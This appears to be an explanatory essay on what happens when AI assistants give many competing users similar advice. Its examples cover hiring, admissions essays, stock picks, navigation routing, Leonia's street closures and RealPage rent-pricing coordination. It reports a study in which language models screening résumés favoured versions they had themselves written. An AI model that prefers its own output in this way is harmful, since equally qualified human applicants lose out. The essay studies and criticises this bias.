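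Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The number of hires per job fell by only 1.5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. The simulation is an extreme case, not a measurement of what has happened, but it suggests that the best applicants can lose out even when an assistant treats everyone alike.

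### The reader may be a person or another model

Better writing doesn't always improve an applicant's chances. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program prohibited AI writing, but in 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detection tool classified as mainly AI-written. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

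Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in 2023 and 2024, applicants who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants. When the essays were also of similar quality, the gap was about 6 points. The program didn't use detection software, but in a separate test its admissions officers could often recognize AI writing, and they rated essays lower when they suspected AI use.

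The researchers accounted for hundreds of details in each application, but something they couldn't observe may explain part of the gap. The result also comes from a single program that banned AI. Even so, an assistant that writes such an essay without mentioning the ban may harm the applicant it is trying to help. It should tell applicants to check the rules before it starts drafting.

AI readers, by contrast, may favor their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools became common and had several language models rewrite them. Most models favored their own version over the human one, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally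 qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

A developer could cause this form of favoritism unintentionally by selling one model to both applicants and employers. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its judgments with those of other models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. An employer can make these changes, but an applicant usually doesn't know whether a person or a model will read the résumé, let alone which model.

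### Trying to beat the market

Beating the stock market is also a contest. Before costs, investors as a whole earn the market's return, so if some do better, others must do worse. An assistant can help everyone invest sensibly, but not all of them can beat the average, whatever advice it gives.

Starting in August 2025, Carlin and colleagues repeatedly asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for portfolios that would beat a market index. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia. Gemini typically recommended four or five stocks. The recommended companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company.

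Over six months, the recommended stocks beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 1.7 percentage points. But large, fast-rising companies had done well in general, and when the researchers compared each stock with similar ones, the advantage shrank to about 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The recommendations exposed investors to the risk of owning only a few companies and showed no skill in choosing them. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026), the researchers asked the kind of questions an untrained investor would ask, so professionals might get different answers.

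The advice may depend a great deal on how people ask. When Choukhmane and colleagues gave a model ordinary people's requests for financial advice, it mostly recommended diversified funds. Carlin and colleagues asked for portfolios that would win a contest and got risky ones.

Giving each investor a different handful of stocks wouldn't solve the problem, because they would all still be taking risks that an index fund avoids. The best advice is therefore not to compete at picking stocks, and the assistant can give that advice to everyone.

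Professional investors who use AI don't necessarily make the same choices. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that the returns of hedge funds that use AI move together less than those of other hedge funds. The AI funds outperformed the others at first, but their advantage declined over time, even for early adopters.

### Different strategies for different rivals

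Applicants for the same job or scholarship have to compete. Some people therefore argue that an assistant should give them different strategies, because an original application may help each of them more than another copy of the standard one.

Originality seems to be getting scarcer. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that application essays are converging on stories that suit the institution instead of revealing each applicant's background. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI raised individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold but narrowed the range of topics they studied as a group.

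A simple example shows who would gain from variety. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants for 10 scholarships use the same assistant, which can suggest a standard essay or an unusual one. The standard essay has a 16% chance of winning, minus half a percentage point for each user who submits it. The unusual essay's chance starts at 10% and falls at the same rate.

| Standard essays | Unusual essays | Chance with standard | Chance with unusual | Scholarships the 20 users can expect |
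|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | – | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 8% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 13 | 7 | 9.5% | 6.5% | 1.7 |

If all 20 users get the standard essay, any one of them would do better with the unusual one. A loyal assistant would therefore suggest the unusual essay to four of them, which raises everyone's chance of winning from 6% to 8%. Both essays then give the same chance, so nobody gets a second-best strategy.

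If three more users get the unusual essay, the group wins slightly more scholarships, but all seven who submit it then have a worse chance than the other 13. A fair draw could choose the seven, but there is little reason to ask them to accept worse odds. Drivers who take a slower road can shorten the average trip for the whole city, whereas these seven would only be helping other users of the same assistant win scholarships at the expense of the 80 applicants who don't use it.

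If all 100 applicants used the assistant, their average chance would stay at 10% however varied their essays were. Originality could help some of them only by lowering the chances of others.

An unusual strategy can be the best choice for an applicant even if it earns a lower score on average. Suppose an essay needs 80 points to win. One applicant's safe essay would score 75, while a risky one would be equally likely to score 60 or 85. The risky essay has a lower average, 72.5, but it gives that applicant a 50% chance of winning instead of none. Someone whose safe essay would score 82 should stick with it. An assistant that explains this to both applicants will give them different advice without treating either one worse.

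An assistant can also ask each applicant what they have done and why they want the place. The essays will then reflect real differences between the applicants, which helps the people choosing between them. If the assistant picked each applicant's strategy at random, the essays would still look different, but selectors would learn nothing about the applicants from those differences.

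## Who may decide to coordinate users' choices

When an assistant divides drivers between roads, or students between schools, someone has decided what the division is for and how much anyone may lose by it. The developer usually makes that decision by default, because it writes the assistant's instructions. Users could instead make it themselves by joining a coordination scheme, or a public authority or an independent body could make it for them, though some people would prefer that nobody made it.

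### Which aim?

Before an assistant can coordinate drivers, somebody has to choose a goal. Suppose road A runs past houses and road B is a longer highway. As before, A takes 20 + 80x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, and B always takes 60. Suppose also that a trip on A burns 2 + x liters of fuel, since cars in heavy traffic keep stopping and starting, and a trip on B burns 3. The average trip then burns

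x(2 + x) + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x + x² liters,

which is smallest when half the drivers take each road.

| Aim | Share on A | Average trip | Average fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average trip | 25% | 55 minutes | 2.81 liters |
| Least fuel | 50% | 60 minutes | 2.75 liters |
| Quiet streets | 0% | 60 minutes | 3.00 liters |

No calculation can show which row is right, because that depends on how much a quiet evening is worth compared with five minutes of a stranger's time. Aiming for equal burdens doesn't show this either, because drivers can take turns on A, but the people who live beside it get the traffic every day.

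The same conflict arises in real cities. In *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. As more drivers followed the apps, traffic moved onto highways and other main roads, which make up about 6% of each network. In Florence, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% when nobody used an app to 36% when everyone did. This shift may please people who live on side streets but not those who live beside main roads.

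TomTom's eco-friendly routes followed a similar pattern. In Rome, four of the six services increased total emissions in heavy traffic once enough drivers used them. The simulation relied on typical traffic conditions, so a real app with live data might route some drivers around a jam.

### Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, and drivers have used it as a shortcut for decades. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that navigation apps such as Waze had begun sending thousands of cars a day through the town. Some residents couldn't get out of their driveways, according to Rojc (2018), in *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets*. When drivers asked the apps for a quick way to the bridge, much of the resulting burden fell on residents, who hadn't asked the apps for anything.

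In January 2018 the council of Leonia, a town with only 18 police officers, closed more than 70 streets, by Courthouse News's count, to through traffic at rush hour. Residents and people with business in town were exempt. Offenders faced a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail. The police chief said Waze had changed its app to show the closures, the Butler Eagle reported.

The borough's attorney later said that the town had never enforced the ordinance, according to News 12 New Jersey. The signs and apps may have been enough to keep some people away. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that local businesses complained of losing customers and that the town changed the signs.

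Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia every workday, sued the town. She said that without the side streets she had to sit in traffic bound for New York. In May, the state's attorney general called the closures "legally invalid." By then nearby Weehawken had adopted a similar ordinance, according to the Associated Press (2018).

A judge struck down Leonia's ordinances on August 30, 2018. Bariso (2018) explains in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* that they affected Grand Avenue, a state highway, and that the town had never obtained the state's approval. CBS News reported that the town had to remove its signs and tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open. In September, Leonia passed two replacement ordinances. One covered streets away from the state highway, and the town said this ordinance needed no state approval. The other covered streets that meet the highway, and the town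 planned to submit it to the state. The town also asked the judge to reconsider.

The August ruling was about who may set traffic rules. The court did not find that the apps had done anything wrong, or that commuters have a right to use residential streets. Under New Jersey law, a town must notify its neighbors before adopting a traffic rule that affects their roads, and it needs the state's approval if the rule affects a state highway. This is sensible because Leonia's council answers only to people who live in Leonia, while the state also answers to people who live elsewhere, such as Rosa.

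Similar problems have occurred since. Cornacchia and colleagues recount that in October 2024, travelers in the Italian mountains followed Google Maps around a highway queue and got stuck in traffic jams that wound through local villages.

### Five candidates

Each possible decision-maker has a different claim to authority and tends to fail in a different way.

| Who decides | Source of authority | What they know | Whom they answer to | Typical failure |
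|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user, by opting in | Control over their own trip | Their own needs | Themselves | Too few people join |
| The company | Users' choice of its product | Traffic and users' responses | Owners, customers and courts | Ignores people who aren't customers |
| A public authority | Law and elections | Local conditions and complaints | Voters and courts | Favors its own voters, or acts slowly |
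| An independent body | Expertise and a mandate from others | Methods, but often not the data | Whoever appoints it | Lacks the power to enforce its advice |
| Nobody | No one has agreed to a planner | Only what each person sees | No one | Crowding continues |

Drivers who opt in to slower routes give the assistant the clearest permission, since they can choose to give up their own time. But however many drivers opt in, they can't consent to extra traffic on behalf of others, so people who live along the detour, or children and parents at a school it passes, still have a complaint.

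The company usually knows the most. Google could compare speeds across whole cities because it runs the app and collects the data. But outsiders find such results hard to check. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2021 Google study in Salt Lake City that found 6.5% shorter travel times and 1.7% lower emissions, but note that nobody else can replicate it. A company also has little commercial reason to consider people like Leonia's residents, who lose out whether or not they use its app.

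Public authorities can take those people into account and make rules that apply to everyone, but they can also abuse that power. In 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in Fort Lee, next door to Leonia, after an aide to the governor wrote, "Time for some traffic problems in Fort Lee." Courthouse News describes this as political vengeance. Elections and courts protect only partly against such abuse, because it takes time for the public to find out what happened.

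An independent body may be better at checking a policy than at choosing one. Traffic engineers can work out whether a detour saves time and whether the lottery that assigns drivers to it is fair, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether shorter commutes matter more than quieter streets. Doctors have a better claim to write guidelines for each other's patients because they share a professional aim, though even they disagree about costs.

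If nobody coordinates users' choices, no planner gains power over their trips, which is reasonable where crowding does little harm. But it isn't neutral, because uncoordinated advice can still shift traffic from one place to another. Navigation apps filled Leonia with highway traffic by finding each driver a fast route, though they weren't designed to divert traffic to the town.

### A rival that promises the fastest route

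Even a well-designed scheme can fail if users are free to switch to another assistant. Suppose a thousand drivers use an assistant that sends a quarter of them to road A, the faster road, each day, and the drivers take turns. Everyone's trips average 55 minutes. A rival then offers to send its users to A every day, and the first assistant makes room for them by sending fewer of its own users there.

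| Share using the rival | Rival's users | First assistant's users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 55 minutes |
| 10% | 40 minutes | 56.7 minutes |
| 20% | 40 minutes | 58.8 minutes |
| 25% | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The drivers who leave the scheme first save 15 minutes. Each departure makes the scheme worse for those who remain and gives them more reason to leave. Once a quarter of drivers have left, the rest get the slow road every day and no longer benefit from the scheme. By the time half have left, no driver benefits from it.

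A less ambitious scheme is more stable. If the first assistant sends 55% of drivers to B instead of 75%, the first driver to switch to a rival saves about two minutes, which may not be worth learning a new app for. Google's experiment changed so few trips, and favored routes so close in travel time, that a competitor would have had little time saving to advertise.

A single dominant assistant wouldn't have this problem, because its users would have no better assistant to switch to. For the same reason, they would be stuck with it if it chose the wrong aim, sold the fast road to advertisers or divided the burden unfairly. Its unelected developer would in effect be setting the city's traffic policy.

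Competition between navigation services doesn't necessarily spread traffic out. In simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, routes from different services overlapped by 70% to 97% on average, and a mixture of services had much the same effect as a single one. A city with several services could therefore be as crowded as a city with only one, but with no single company able to relieve the crowding.

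A toll can solve the problem because it applies to every driver, whichever app they use. If drivers value the toll on A as much as 20 minutes of their time, a quarter of them can take A, as the system optimum requires, without anyone wanting to switch. Imposing a toll requires public authority. If the companies instead agreed not to recommend the fastest route, they might break competition law, because they would be agreeing to make their products worse.

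### When coordination becomes collusion

Competition law matters even more when an assistant advises businesses. Landlords who compete for the same tenants have to lower their rents, so from their point of view competition is a kind of crowding. An algorithm that reduced this crowding would help landlords by making renters pay more.

The US government accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of coordinating landlords' prices. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential data from competing landlords, such as new leases and expected vacancies, to recommend prices to each of them. The government also alleged that the software's "guardrails" overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom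 apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords reject a recommended price, and an outside monitor will check its compliance for three years.

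One term of the settlement in effect requires RealPage to decorrelate its advice to competing landlords. If a new building has too few records of its own for the software to work, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but it can't use the same borrowed data for competing landlords in one area. The Department of Justice argues that sharing the data would be a way to align their prices.

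A judge approved the settlement in 2026, according to WSOC-TV, but it includes no admission of wrongdoing. A lawyer for RealPage denied wrongdoing and said the government had accepted that the company's product changes were legal. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' class actions.

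Other cases against RealPage continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states that want to keep pursuing theirs. A judge in the District of Columbia has canceled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and they don't establish a general ban on competitors using the same algorithm. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, would let the company keep using pricing software that meets certain conditions, but would bar it from agreeing with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular product.

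Sending commuters down different roads is far from collusion between competitors, because commuters aren't selling anything and no customer pays more. The risk is greater when an assistant advises sellers. Suppose two plumbers separately ask where to advertise, and the assistant sends one to the north of the city and the other to the south so that they don't compete. Each might be glad of the advice, but if the plumbers had agreed to divide the city themselves, they would probably have broken the law. A developer shouldn't assume it can legally arrange the same result for them.

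### Transparency and manipulation

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why those criteria matter. A rule that sends some drivers down slower roads would arguably be one of these criteria. The act applies to Google Maps, which the European Commission has classed as a very large platform since 2023. It is less clear how far the act covers a chatbot's private answers.

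Very large platforms must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling users. This wouldn't guarantee anyone the fastest road, since an assistant can assign detours at random without knowing anything about the driver. These platforms also have to assess the risks they pose to society, though the act doesn't list traffic jams among those risks. Cornacchia and colleagues think simulations like theirs could help authorities manage the platforms' effects on cities.

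Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A navigation app that hid a four-minute detour from a driver would be very unlikely to cause that much harm, but a false warning about an accident might if it delayed someone on the way to a hospital. The article makes no exception for good intentions, so a developer couldn't defend such a warning by pointing to the time it saved other drivers.

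Consumer law covers smaller harms. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company's statement can count as misleading even if it is factually correct, and so can leaving out something important. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Commission's policy is to ask whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

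Both laws mainly cover people's decisions as customers, which clearly include choosing an app but may not include choosing a road. A company that advertises "the fastest route, every time" while deliberately sending some users down slower roads would therefore be in a weak legal position. It could avoid this by advertising accurately, but even a lawful disclosure in the terms of service may not make the advice honest.

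### Banks that use the same models

Financial regulators have considered what happens when many institutions rely on similar advice. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that firms could take similar positions and worsen a crisis by reacting to it in the same way. A 2024 report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, raised similar concerns about shared models and data. Hansen and Lee cite both reports, though in their own experiment AI traders herded less than people did.

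Regulators have responded cautiously. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, two of which concern cyber risks, technology and outside suppliers. It said the practices weren't meant to set an international standard or to influence which AI technology a firm chooses. It planned to publish a final version in October 2026.

A bank that follows all 12 practices could still choose the same model as its competitors, and might be right to if that model is the best one. The bank can't easily tell how many others have done the same, but a supervisor can find out. The Board published guidance for supervisors in October 2025. According to A-Team Insight, the Board suggests tracking how much firms depend on outside suppliers and how closely markets move together.

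Cities could take this approach by requiring large navigation apps to report how many drivers they send down residential streets, without telling the apps which routes to recommend. Officials would then learn about a problem like Leonia's before residents were stuck in their driveways, and could decide whether it called for a closure, a toll or no action.

### What a company may decide alone

A company can reasonably break ties without asking anyone, for example by flipping a coin between North and South. It can also move drivers off an overcrowded road until both roads are equally fast. Both policies are reasonable because neither gives anyone a second-best option.

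However, two routes that are equally good for drivers may not be equally good for everyone else. If South runs past a hospital or along a narrow street, the company should count that against the route, and it should follow any legal restrictions on through traffic. It should also be careful about treating small differences as ties, because half a minute on each of 500 commutes a year adds up to more than four hours. If the company ignores differences that small, it should make sure the same drivers don't always get the slower route.

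The company needs a user's consent before knowingly recommending an option that is noticeably worse for that user. It can ask each time or invite people to join an open scheme, even though a rival can more easily undercut a scheme that people are free to leave. Consent is enough only if the burden falls on the people who gave it, so when a detour would bring heavy traffic to a quiet neighborhood, the company should also involve the local authority.

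Only a public authority may impose a real loss on people who haven't agreed to it. A city can charge a toll or close a street, and during a wildfire it can order one district to leave by the slower road so that another can get out in time. The people affected can vote against the officials responsible or challenge the rule in court. An assistant can pass on such an order, but it should say that it is an order and who gave it, so that nobody mistakes it for advice about the fastest way out.
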